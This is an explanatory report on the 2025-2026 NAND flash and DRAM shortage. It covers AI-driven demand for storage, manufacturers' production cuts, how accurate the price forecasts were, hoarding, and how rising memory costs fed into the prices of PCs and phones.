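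A larger shift would have been very expensive. Han reports in *NAND prices double in six months; Phison CEO predicts years-long shortages* that, according to Phison's chief executive, Khein-Seng Pua, the price of a 1-terabit TLC chip, which holds 128 gigabytes, rose from $4.80 in July 2025 to $10.70 in November. At those prices, the chips for a 122-terabyte SSD would have cost about $4,600 in July and $10,200 in November. Hard drives with the same total capacity would have cost about $1,900 at TrendForce's October price. Cloud providers would have paid less for the flash, because QLC is cheaper than TLC and they negotiate their own prices. But the price gap between flash and hard drives was widening just as they were switching.

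QLC SSDs use about 30% less power than nearline hard drives, StorageNewsletter reports, which saves some money on electricity. But buyers probably paid for SSDs mainly to avoid a year's wait for hard drives, since a new data center isn't much use without storage. Cloud providers had already planned to use more SSDs for data they read fairly often. In September, TrendForce described only some of them as considering SSDs for old records and backups too, which would also require software changes, so it is unclear how much bulk data moved to flash. Even so, by November orders had filled all of the makers' QLC capacity through 2026, according to the DIGITIMES report in Tom's Hardware.

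Phone and PC makers then had trouble getting flash even though they were selling fewer devices. On January 5, TrendForce forecast that demand for laptop SSDs would fall in the first quarter of 2026, partly because PC makers were putting smaller ones in their cheaper models. It still expected contract prices for laptop SSDs to rise by at least 40%, more than for any other flash product, because flash makers were moving supply to data center SSDs. Flash for phones was also short, despite weak demand. Han reports that Phison, which also sells complete SSDs, cut its retail shipments to serve business and industrial customers.

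### AI data on flash

AI systems also need flash for work that hard drives are too slow to do. One example is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the user's prompt. To search by meaning, the system usually represents each passage as a list of numbers. The search can involve many small reads from scattered places, which SSDs can do hundreds or even thousands of times faster than hard drives, according to TrendForce. Seagate says that hard drives support retrieval databases too, which is plausible for the original documents but much less so for the lists of numbers that the system searches.

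The other main use is storing KV caches. At CES, NVIDIA (2026) announced a storage platform that shares these caches between cabinets, so an agent can resume its task on a different processor. NAND Research's *Improving Inference with NVIDIA’s ‘CMX’ Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* describes it as a new tier of flash between the SSDs inside a server and the network storage that a whole data center shares. Ordinary network storage is too slow for KV caches and uses too much power. Nvidia says AI systems can generate up to five times as many tokens a second with its platform as with traditional storage.

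Estimates of how much flash this would take alarmed other buyers. TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Projected to Post Record-High NAND Margins of 40–50%* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that each AI processor in Vera Rubin would come with about 16 terabytes of flash. A 72-processor cabinet could have up to 1,152 terabytes, about 15 times its DRAM capacity and enough for more than 23,000 of GLM-4.5's largest caches. Wccftech's *Think SSDs Are Getting Expensive?* gives an estimate of 115.2 million terabytes for Nvidia's Rubin cabinets by 2027. That is enough for 100,000 full cabinets, or for 225 million laptops with 512 gigabytes each.

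Nvidia's platform was not due until the second half of 2026, so it can't have used much flash in January. It mattered then mainly as a reason to expect more demand, and TechTarget's *Nvidia's new KV cache makes waves in enterprise storage* reports fears that it would worsen the shortage and raise prices for other companies. IT之家 reports that by the third quarter TrendForce was naming KV caches and retrieval databases as the flash market's main source of growth, which more than made up for weak sales of consumer devices. TrendForce News' *NAND’s 2026 Playbook* (2026) reports that in July Samsung expected enterprise SSDs to bring in over 60% of its flash revenue for the year, more than 20 percentage points above their share in 2025.

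Besides AI, DIGITIMES points to ordinary servers as a reason for the orders. Companies replace these servers every four to six years, and replacements were coming due.

### Why there was so little spare flash

Flash makers began 2025 with too much flash. Prices had been falling since the third quarter of 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix were cutting output by more than 10%, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung and SK hynix Reportedly to Cut NAND Production by 10%* (2025). Micron, Kioxia and SanDisk had similar plans. Part of the reduction came from upgrading production lines, which make nothing while engineers replace their equipment.

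The cuts continued after demand recovered. TrendForce News' *NAND Giants Reportedly Cut Output in 2H25 as Prices Surge* (2025) cites a November report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Samsung, SK Hynix, Kioxia and Micron had all reduced output in the second half of the year. Chosun Biz described this as a coordinated push to raise prices that had been close to cost. Similar cuts don't prove an agreement, because all four companies had been through the same period of poor profits and each had its own reason to be cautious.

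In January 2026 the research firm Omdia expected Samsung and SK Hynix to reduce production further that year, Samsung from 4.9 million wafers to just under 4.7 million and SK Hynix from 1.9 million to 1.7 million. Heise's *Further scarcity* notes that this need not mean less storage. Together, the two companies would process about 6% fewer wafers, and a line that switches from TLC to QLC gets a third more data from each wafer. Omdia had also overestimated the two companies' cuts in 2025. According to GMT8 Press, Citigroup expected the world's flash supply to grow in 2026, but more slowly than demand (16.5% against 21.4%).

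Some makers were meanwhile converting flash capacity to DRAM. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix had converted its M15 factory in Cheongju during the downturn, which left Dalian in China as the only site where it could expand flash production. Wang and Chen write in *Samsung reportedly converts NAND lines to DRAM* that Samsung was reportedly preparing in November 2025 to convert parts of its flash lines in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong. By February 2, TrendForce was describing this as a wider trend. Orders for flash far exceeded what makers could produce, but makers expected to earn more from DRAM. ZDNet estimated that Samsung's and SK Hynix's flash margins were in the 20% range at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce News.

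One of the flash lines that Samsung closed, Line 12 in Hwaseong, was probably a smaller loss than its capacity of 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month suggests. It was Samsung's last line for flat, single-layer flash, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026). Newer chips have more than 200 layers and hold far more data. Samsung planned to stop making flash there as early as March 2026 and use the building for the final stages of DRAM production, such as wiring. It had told customers about the closure in 2025 and expected its plant in Xi'an, China, to make up the lost output.

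Closures like this were hardest on customers who needed the older chips. Samsung had been the largest supplier of MLC flash, which stores two bits per cell, and was due to make its last shipments in June 2026. TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026) forecast that the world's capacity to make MLC flash would fall by 41.7% that year.

### Flash prices around January 2026

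Pua's figures for the 1-terabit chip fit other reports from the time. TrendForce News reported that the spot price of wafers of 512-gigabit TLC chips rose 17% in one week in November 2025, to $6.455 per chip. Han and Chen reported in *Phison sets 3 supply strategies amid NAND shortage and wafer price surge* that larger chips also became much more expensive in China.

| Product | Period | Price change | Source |
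|---|---|---|---|
| 1-terabit TLC chip | July to November 2025 | $4.80 to $10.70 (up 123%) | Han |
| Chips of 512 gigabits or more, spot price in China | October–December 2025 | Up more than 100% | Han and Chen |
| All flash, contract price | January–March 2026 | Up 33–38% (January 5 forecast) | TrendForce |
| All flash, contract price | January–March 2026 | Up 55–60% (February 2 forecast) | TrendForce |
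| Enterprise SSDs, contract price | January–March 2026 | Up 53–58% (February 2 forecast) | TrendForce |

Some buyers with annual contracts did better. A Kioxia manager said in January that prices under these agreements would rise by as much as 30% in some cases, according to SemiMedia's *NAND flash prices seen rising amid AI-driven demand and output cuts* (2026). By then Kioxia had sold nearly all the flash it could make in 2026, so new customers could not count on the same terms.

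Flash was still easier to get than DRAM. When Heise compared prices in January, SSD prices had risen by 80–100%, while DDR5 kits cost at least three times as much as before. But flash prices kept climbing into the summer. Samsung's average flash price rose by more than 65% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, while the number of bits the company shipped grew only slightly.

### How does this differ from the DRAM shortage?

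The flash shortage came from a sudden increase in orders after a long period of cuts. The DRAM shortage then made it worse, because companies that make both could earn more by using flash lines for DRAM. Flash has no equivalent of HBM, which uses much more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. Enterprise SSDs use much the same flash as laptop SSDs, and those with QLC need less silicon per bit.

Flash makers can also raise output faster than DRAM makers without new buildings. They can add layers or put more bits in each cell, while DRAM makers have to shrink circuits that are already extremely small. Converting a flash line still takes months, and a wafer then takes another two to four months to pass through it.

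In 2026 this advantage helped buyers little. Citigroup expected DRAM supply to grow by 17.5%, slightly more than flash. The two large Korean makers were limiting their flash output and upgrading existing lines instead of building many new ones. In July, TrendForce expected flash supply to grow faster in 2027 as those upgrades and some new factories came into use. By November it was forecasting a surplus of flash, with contract prices falling from the first quarter of that year, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Seagate, by contrast, was not increasing the number of hard drives it made. It had already allocated the vast majority of its nearline output into 2028, as ITPro's *AI helps Seagate sell out of exabyte hard drives* reported in July.

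## How far did memory prices rise, and did forecasters foresee it?

By the third quarter of 2026, contract prices for conventional DRAM were roughly five times what they had been a year earlier. In January 2026, forecasters expected large increases, but prices rose about twice as much in the first quarter as Counterpoint had forecast, and much more than TrendForce had first estimated.

### The January forecasts

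On January 5, TrendForce forecast that first-quarter contract prices would rise 55–60% for conventional DRAM and 33–38% for flash. On February 2, it raised these forecasts to 90–95% and 55–60%. The actual DRAM increase was 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). At the midpoint of each range, DRAM that cost $100 in the previous quarter would have cost about $158 under the January forecast but actually cost about $196.

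Counterpoint underestimated the rise by more. In December 2025, its memory research director expected prices to rise another 15–20% in the first quarter of 2026 (Hwang, 2025). In January, the firm forecast a 40–50% rise that quarter and a further 20% in the second, Aigazine reports. Before the first quarter ended, Counterpoint found that memory prices had already risen 80–90%, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that prices also passed the "AI Stretch Case", a scenario that analysts had treated as the absolute upper limit.

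Factories can hardly change their output in four weeks, so TrendForce must have revised its forecast mainly because its view of demand changed. In January, it assumed that laptop sales would weaken and that PC makers might put less memory in each machine. But PC makers turned out to have shipped more computers than expected at the end of 2025, which left them short of DRAM. By February, TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to at least double in one quarter.

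Server DRAM prices were initially forecast to rise by "more than 60%". Cloud providers and server makers then bid against each other for annual agreements in January, and the forecast rose to around 90%. Orders for enterprise SSDs were also growing quickly, and some buyers were stockpiling them.

By early January, TrendForce knew that American cloud providers were ordering more memory and that manufacturers had almost none in stock. It seems to have misjudged how much other buyers would pay for the remaining supply.

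### The same mistake in the autumn

Forecasts for the last quarter of 2025 had also started too low. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13%. On October 29 it raised this to 18–23% and warned that another increase was likely (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Four weeks later it raised the forecast to 45–50%, which proved correct (*Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025).

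Even Samsung may not have foreseen how high prices would go. In September it reportedly told major customers to expect increases of 15–30% for phone DRAM and 5–10% for phone flash, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans Q4 Memory Price Hikes* (2025).

TrendForce's first forecasts for the two quarters together implied a rise of about 74%, but prices rose about 188%. Its later forecasts were much more accurate, but TrendForce deserves less credit for them because buyers and sellers had presumably agreed on many of the quarter's prices by late November. Memory makers have an interest in large published increases, which may have inflated the forecasts, but the first ones were still too low in both quarters.

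### Quarter by quarter

The table shows TrendForce's forecasts of how much contract prices would change from the previous quarter. Where there is no final price figure, it shows revenue growth instead, which also reflects changes in the amount sold.

| Quarter | DRAM forecast | DRAM outcome | Flash forecast | Flash outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | – | revenue +31% | – | – |
| 4Q25 | 8–13%, then 18–23%, then 45–50% | 45–50% | 5–10% | – |
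| 1Q26 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% | 33–38%, then 55–60% | – |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% | revenue +60% | 70–75% | revenue +77% |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% | 13–18% (October estimate), revenue +24.5% | 10–15% | revenue +25% |
| 4Q26 | 10–15% | not yet known | 15–20% | not yet known |

DRAM here means conventional DRAM, except that the revenue figures include HBM. The flash revenue figures cover the five largest listed makers.

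The second-quarter forecasts in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) seem to have been about right. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% while the number of bits sold grew only modestly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Flash revenue rose 77%, which TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) attributes largely to higher prices.

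The flash forecast for the last quarter of 2025 was too low, since spot prices for large chips in China doubled within the quarter.

The DRAM changes compound as follows, with the third quarter of 2025 as 100 and the middle of each range:

- 4Q25: 100 × 1.475 = 147.5
- 1Q26: 147.5 × 1.955 = 288
- 2Q26: 288 × 1.605 = 463
- 3Q26: 463 × 1.155 = 535
- 4Q26: 535 × 1.125 = 601 (forecast)

Conventional DRAM would therefore cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the summer of 2025. The multiple is 5.5 using the bottom of every range and 6.6 using the top. From the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026, the index rises about fourfold. That matches the rise Deloitte expected for AI server DRAM in 2026, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026).

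### Why do other sources give different figures?

Some published increases are much larger. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives rises of about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. It credits the figures to TrendForce, but says TrendForce was citing other reports. With these figures, the index would end the year at about 870 instead of 601.

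Revenue can be used to check these price figures. DRAM revenue roughly doubled, from $97 billion in the first quarter to $192.6 billion in the third. Rises of 80% and 40% would have multiplied contract prices by 2.5, so revenue could only have doubled if average prices lagged far behind contract prices or makers sold much less memory. At the midpoints of TrendForce's own ranges, prices would have multiplied by 1.85 and makers would have sold about 7% more bits, which fits the modest growth in shipments. The larger figures may describe particular products, or new contracts without a price cap.

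They may also be asking prices. In July 2026, suppliers were signaling third-quarter increases of around 30%, and more for server modules and enterprise SSDs, according to Li (2026) in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*. In October, TrendForce still estimated an increase of 13–18% for conventional DRAM. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because Barclays found that DDR5 contract prices had risen 20% over three months and DDR4 prices 24%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

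Another difference is whether a figure includes HBM. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) give both versions of TrendForce's figures:

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | Including HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 45–50% | 50–55% |
| 1Q26 (February forecast) | 90–95% | 80–85% |
| 3Q26 (estimate) | 13–18% | 8–13% |
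| 4Q26 (forecast) | 10–15% | 15–20% |

HBM lowered the average price for much of 2026. Its contract prices fell that year, partly because HBM3E became cheaper and the newer HBM4 was late, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that by the second quarter, HBM had lost its large premium over conventional DRAM and was selling for nearly the same price.

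In the fourth quarter of 2026, HBM was again raising the average price of DRAM. HBM4 was heading toward $4 a gigabit, compared with about $2 for DRAM overall, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar. Suppose HBM makes up 10% of all DRAM bits, and both HBM and conventional DRAM cost $2 a gigabit. If conventional DRAM then rises 12% to $2.24 and HBM4 at $4 replaces half of the older HBM, the average price rises 16%, even though no type of DRAM has risen more than 12%.

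Makers' average selling prices rose less than contract prices in the last quarter of 2025. Contract prices including HBM rose 50–55%, while Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 40%, SK Hynix's around 25% and Micron's 17%. Evertiq explains that Micron had negotiated its prices earlier than its Korean rivals, and that SK Hynix earned more of its revenue from HBM, whose prices change less. The contract price increases therefore overstated how quickly the average buyer's costs were rising.

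### Higher prices or more memory?

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, were up only about 4%. The average price per bit follows from these two figures:

Revenue: 1 + 3.69 = 4.69 times as high

Bits: 1.04 times as many

Price per bit: 4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5 times as high

At the previous year's prices, the extra bits would have raised revenue from about $42 billion to $44 billion, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. TrendForce's figures, which are close to Counterpoint's, show revenue rising from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion, or 365%.

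The shipment figure is less certain, because TechRadar doesn't make clear whether the 4% is annual or quarterly growth. If it is quarterly, annual growth was probably closer to the 16–20% that IDC and Micron expected for 2026. The average price would then be about four times as high, and most of the revenue growth would still come from higher prices.

Both results are lower than the 5.3-fold rise in the conventional DRAM index. This makes sense because the average includes HBM and memory sold under older agreements.

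Counterpoint's average of $1.90 a gigabit was also well above prices in the previous boom. Server modules cost about $1 a gigabit at its peak in 2018, though the two figures cover different products.

### One chip and one memory kit

*Fortune* figures cited by TechRadar put the contract price of a 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) DDR5 chip at $48 in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier. The later price is 5.5 times the earlier one, close to the rise in the index.

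Rojas reports that the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older part with half the capacity, cost $26 in September and $27.50 in October. At those prices, DDR4 cost more per gigabyte than the newer DDR5.

Shop prices seem to have risen earlier than contract prices. In Akihabara, the price of 32 gigabytes of DDR5 rose from about 17,000 yen in mid-October 2025 to over 47,000 yen in early December. Eleven months later, a pair of 16-gigabyte modules cost about 60,000 yen, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少 [11月前半のメモリ価格]*. The three prices may be for slightly different kits, but about 70% of the increase seems to have come in the first seven weeks, when contract prices had barely begun to catch up.

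Larger modules cost much more per gigabyte. A pair of 64-gigabyte modules was 550,000 yen, or about 4,300 yen a gigabyte, compared with 1,900 yen for the smaller kit. Servers need large modules too, so competition from data centers may explain the difference.

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit in the United States cost an average of about $675 in late November 2026 and was still getting more expensive. A kit that size contains 16 of the 2-gigabyte chips, which alone would have cost $768 at the September contract price. Shops could sell the kit for less only if its chips came from older stock, the spot market or a cheaper contract. Retail prices could therefore keep rising for a while even if contract prices leveled off.

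### Why did the rise slow down?

TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, compared with more than 90% in the first. Price ceilings covered nearly half of all purchases, and Evertiq reports that PC and phone makers were close to the limit of what they could pay. TrendForce also expected memory makers to ship more memory as they expanded capacity and moved to newer manufacturing processes.

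The price ceilings in long-term agreements hold down the average price increase, so the average understates the rise for buyers without such agreements. If half of all purchases can rise by only 5% and the other half rises 20%, the average increase is 12.5%.

Since the summer, phone and PC makers had been reaching the limit of the price increases they could absorb. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), published in July, already forecast smaller increases for that reason and because prices were already so high.

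That high starting point also makes the percentages misleading. A 10–15% rise on a $48 chip is $5 to $7, more than half of what the chip cost in October 2025. In dollars, the price per chip probably rose more in the last quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, when it rose almost 50%.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), a report from Taiwan, was more pessimistic about supply. Its industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This is very hard to believe for the whole industry, because makers were adding capacity and moving to denser chips. It might be accurate for some customers, such as firms that assemble memory modules, because more of the supply went to servers.

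Prices for different types of flash were starting to diverge. In the October forecast, enterprise SSDs were the only memory whose price was expected to rise faster than in the previous quarter. But in November, the contract price of the basic flash used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). That flash had become so expensive and hard to get that customers switched to other types. The price of PC DRAM reached another record the same month but rose more slowly, and TrendForce expected smaller increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

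### How much did hoarding add?

Hoarding can raise prices a lot even if each buyer adds only a little stock. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if every buyer adds one week's supply to its stock during a quarter, demand that quarter rises by about 8%. In early 2026, DRAM makers had almost no stock and could not quickly produce 8% more, so buyers would have had to outbid each other. Once buyers have the extra stock, demand returns to normal, and it falls below normal if they start using that stock up.

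There is good evidence that buyers did this. Some stockpiled enterprise SSDs in the first quarter, and PC makers built up large stocks of laptop SSDs in the first half of 2026. In October, PC makers were still buying DRAM aggressively because they expected shortages in 2027, according to Evertiq. Most of these companies planned to use the memory, so their buying was closer to insurance than to the speculation of traders such as the DDR4 seller in Beijing.

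The forecasts may have contributed to the price rise. A PC maker that reads in January that DRAM prices will rise by more than half within three months has a strong reason to buy immediately, which pushes prices up further. This may also help explain why forecasters kept underestimating the increase.

Memory prices in Akihabara's shops nearly tripled in one quarter in late 2025, while contract prices rose by less than half, which looks like the result of panic buying. Shop prices then stayed high and contract prices later rose by even more, so the jump wasn't a bubble in the usual sense. A buyer who paid 47,000 yen for a kit in December 2025 still paid less than almost anyone could in November 2026.

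The spot market gives some idea of what happens when speculative demand fades. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reports that by June 2026, DRAM trading was subdued and buyers were resisting higher quotes. 서's *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (2026) reports that in November, sellers were cutting prices to clear their stocks, especially of DDR4, while buyers waited for further falls. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies were also putting off purchases because DRAM had become too expensive.

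Contract prices still kept rising. If hoarding had been the main reason for the high prices, this weakness would probably have spread to contracts by then. Hoarding more likely sped up the rise in late 2025 and early 2026 than raised the level prices eventually reached, though nobody has measured how much it contributed. It is hard to be sure because PC makers and cloud providers were still building large stocks in late 2026, so part of that year's demand may have been for memory they would not need until 2027.

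## How does a dearer memory chip become a dearer device?

Once a device maker has used up its stock of memory, a higher contract price raises its bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in a device. The maker decides how much of the increase to take out of its profit, and the retailer sets the shop price. In 2026, higher contract prices took from a few weeks to about eight months to affect shop prices.

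### Stocks and contracts delay the increase

Phone makers normally keep eight to ten weeks' supply of memory, but some had less than four weeks' supply by December 2025, according to TrendForce. Suppose the contract price doubles at the start of a 13-week quarter, and a maker uses its oldest chips first. Its average memory cost that quarter rises by 23% if it started with ten weeks of stock, and by 69% if it started with four. In the next quarter, it pays the full new price in either case.

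Winston Cheng, finance chief of the largest PC maker, Lenovo, told Bloomberg TV on November 24, 2025, that the company's component inventories were roughly 50% above normal, The Edge Singapore reports. That figure covers other parts as well as memory. Lenovo also said it had enough memory for 2026 and would not pass on higher costs that quarter, according to KrASIA's *Lenovo builds buffer for chip crunch*.

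Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo stockpiles RAM as prices skyrocket* (2025) took this to mean that Lenovo already had a year's supply in stock. That is unlikely, since an extra 50% would turn ten weeks of stock into only fifteen. Most of Lenovo's memory for 2026 was probably still on order under contracts, which may guarantee a quantity without fixing its price. TrendForce reports that Lenovo later warned of price increases anyway.

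Apple's protection lasted longer. IDC says that large cash reserves and long-term supply agreements let Apple and Samsung secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. On January 29, 2026, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that memory had had a "minimal impact" on gross margin in the December quarter and would have a slightly larger one in the next, according to AppleInsider. Apple forecast a margin of 48–49%, and one analyst was "shocked" that it was so high, Fortune (2026) reports. But Cook also said that market prices were still rising significantly and that Apple would consider a range of options, according to Wccftech. In June, about eight months after contract prices began to climb steeply, Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads.

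HP's stock of memory chips ran down sooner than it had planned. In November 2025, its then chief executive, Enrique Lores, expected higher memory prices to have almost no effect before May, according to HP's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). HP forecast that its PC business would keep an operating margin of 5–6% until then. In February 2026, it said the margin would stay below 5% for the rest of the financial year because its memory costs were roughly doubling from one quarter to the next. HP had long-term agreements for all the memory it needed that year. But when an analyst asked whether these also fixed the price, the head of its PC business, Ketan Patel, said only that they protected supply, according to HP's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

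Prices that a device maker has already agreed with customers can add to the delay. Lores said HP would raise prices as soon as its contracts with customers allowed. Some consumers bought early to avoid the increase, which lifted HP's sales in the quarter ending in January.

For device makers with little memory in stock, costs could rise faster than device prices. Phone makers' memory contracts for the first quarter of 2026 became final only in mid-March, according to TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026). Chinese brands then took the rare step of raising the prices of older models. According to TechSpot (2026), Carl Pei, who runs the small phone maker Nothing, said the cost of memory for its Phone (4a) more than doubled between design and launch and then doubled again.

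### How much does the cost of the parts rise?

Suppose memory makes up a share *s* of a device's parts cost, and its price rises to *m* times the old level. If nothing else changes:

Increase in parts cost = s(m − 1)

Memory's new share = sm ÷ (1 − s + sm)

For example, if memory is 16% of the parts cost and its price doubles, the parts cost rises by 16%. Memory's share rises to 28% rather than 32% because the total has grown too.

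The effect on the shop price depends on the maker's and retailer's margins. If parts make up 60% of the price and their cost rises by 16%, the price rises by about 10% when the maker and retailer add only the extra dollars they pay. If they keep the same percentage margins, it rises by the full 16%. Counterpoint Research's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate between these two cases. For a phone that costs shops about $800, an increase of more than $150 in parts cost could add more than $200 to the retail price.

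The formula roughly fits what happened to phones. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge Intensifies Retail Pricing Pressure* (2026) estimates that the contract price of a common combination, 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash, tripled in the year to the first quarter of 2026. It says memory's share of a phone's parts cost rose from 10–15% to 30–40%. If the memory price triples, the formula gives a rise from 10–15% to 25–35%.

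### What HP's figures imply

HP's figures are the best known for PCs, but its executives didn't always describe them in the same way:

- November 2025: Lores said that "memory costs" were 15–18% of "the cost of a typical PC".
- February 2026: Karen Parkhill, the finance chief, said that "memory and storage costs" had been 15–18% of the PC bill of materials. HP now estimated "roughly 35% for the year".
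- November 2026: Parkhill said that the share had been "closer to 40 percent" in the quarter to October, according to Alspach (2026), in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*.

The later wording is more precise, and Parkhill used it twice, so the original 15–18% probably included storage too. The 35% was a forecast for the whole financial year, and HP expected the largest effect in the second half. Rearranging the formula gives the rise in HP's spending on memory and storage per PC, if the other parts cost the same as before.

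| | If the share was 15% at first | If it was 18% at first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 35%: memory and storage cost | 3.1 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| Share of 35%: total parts cost | up 31% | up 26% |
| Share of 40%: memory and storage cost | 3.8 times as much | 3.0 times as much |
| Share of 40%: total parts cost | up 42% | up 37% |

A share that doubled from about 17% to 35% therefore means that memory and storage cost well over twice as much. The later figures are also consistent with contract prices for conventional DRAM, which were about 3.6 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025.

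The estimate depends on the starting share. If Lores's figure left out storage, and memory and storage together were 22% of the parts cost, a share of 35% would mean that their cost rose to only 1.9 times its earlier level. HP also changed its products during the year. If it put less memory in each PC, the price per gigabyte rose by more than the table suggests, while a shift to expensive models with more memory would mean it rose by less. HP expects these costs to keep rising in its 2027 financial year, though more slowly, but it will stop updating the figure, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026).

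HP did not recover the whole increase in memory costs. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reports that revenue from HP's PC business rose 14% to $11.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, although it shipped 29% fewer units. The PC business's operating margin fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). These figures imply that its operating profit fell from about $600 million to $350 million. Profit per PC fell only about 17%, so HP lost more from selling fewer PCs than from earning less on each.

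### A cheap phone and an expensive phone

Memory made up 32% of the parts cost of phones under $400 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Omdia figures in Android Authority (2026). IDC put the share at 10–15% for a high-end phone. The table shows how a threefold rise in memory prices would affect two phones with these shares, using 12.5% for the high-end one. The selling prices and total parts costs are assumptions.

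| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the shop | $150 | $800 |
| Parts cost before | $110 | $400 |
| Memory before | $35 | $50 |
| Memory after | $106 | $150 |
| Parts cost after | $180 (up 64%) | $500 (up 25%) |
| Memory's new share | 59% | 30% |
| Left after parts, at the old price | –$30 | $300 |
| Price increase needed to recover the cost | 47% | 12.5% |

The expensive phone's parts go up by more dollars, but its maker still has $300 left to pay for everything else. The cheap phone's parts now cost more than the phone used to sell for. The cheap phone's new memory share matches the 59% that Omdia reports for phones under $400 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 64% for phones under $100.

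Estimates of memory's share of parts cost vary widely. For the same quarter, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) put it at 43% for a typical phone with a wholesale price under $200. It expected the parts cost to rise 25% in that quarter, which implies that memory's share was about 29% before the increase. Counterpoint expected retail prices to rise by around $30 for cheap phones and $150 to $200 for some flagships. On the cheap phone in the table, $30 would cover a 25% increase in parts cost but less than half of a 64% increase.

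Expensive phones were less protected than the table suggests. In December 2025, Counterpoint estimated that parts costs would rise about 25% for low-end phones, 15% for mid-range ones and 10% for high-end ones (Sohail, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026, they had risen 70%, 52% and nearly 50% over a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026). DRAM had overtaken the processor as the most expensive part of a premium phone, at least in the 16-gigabyte version Counterpoint examined. But even a 50% rise would leave the maker of the expensive phone in the table with $200 after paying for parts.

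### What can a maker do about it?

Raising the price makes sense if most customers will still buy. If the maker of the $800 phone adds $100, it has $400 left from each sale instead of $300, so it earns more as long as it loses less than a quarter of its sales. Customers for premium phones and business PCs often have few cheaper alternatives they would accept, but someone with $150 to spend on a phone may keep their old one if the price rises.

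A maker can also keep the price the same and fit less memory. IDC (2026) gives the example of a phone that once had 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage and now has 8 GB and 128 GB. This works best when buyers hardly notice the difference. HP has software that monitors how business customers use their PCs, and the company planned to use the data to recommend how much memory they need.

Putting less memory in a device saves only a limited amount. If DRAM triples in price, a maker that cuts 12 gigabytes to 8 still pays twice as much for memory as before. Keeping the cost level would mean cutting to 4 gigabytes, which would make many phones much worse. Cheap phones already have so little memory that there isn't much to remove.

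Makers therefore looked for savings elsewhere. Some Chinese brands chose older types of screen, which saved $3 to $5 a phone, or reused the previous generation of processor, which cut the cost of that part by 30–40%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (2026). Samsung used its own processor in the standard Galaxy S26 to save money, but memory prices rose far more than it had expected, according to Data Centre Review's *Soaring memory prices dampen sentiment as AI swallows output* (2026).

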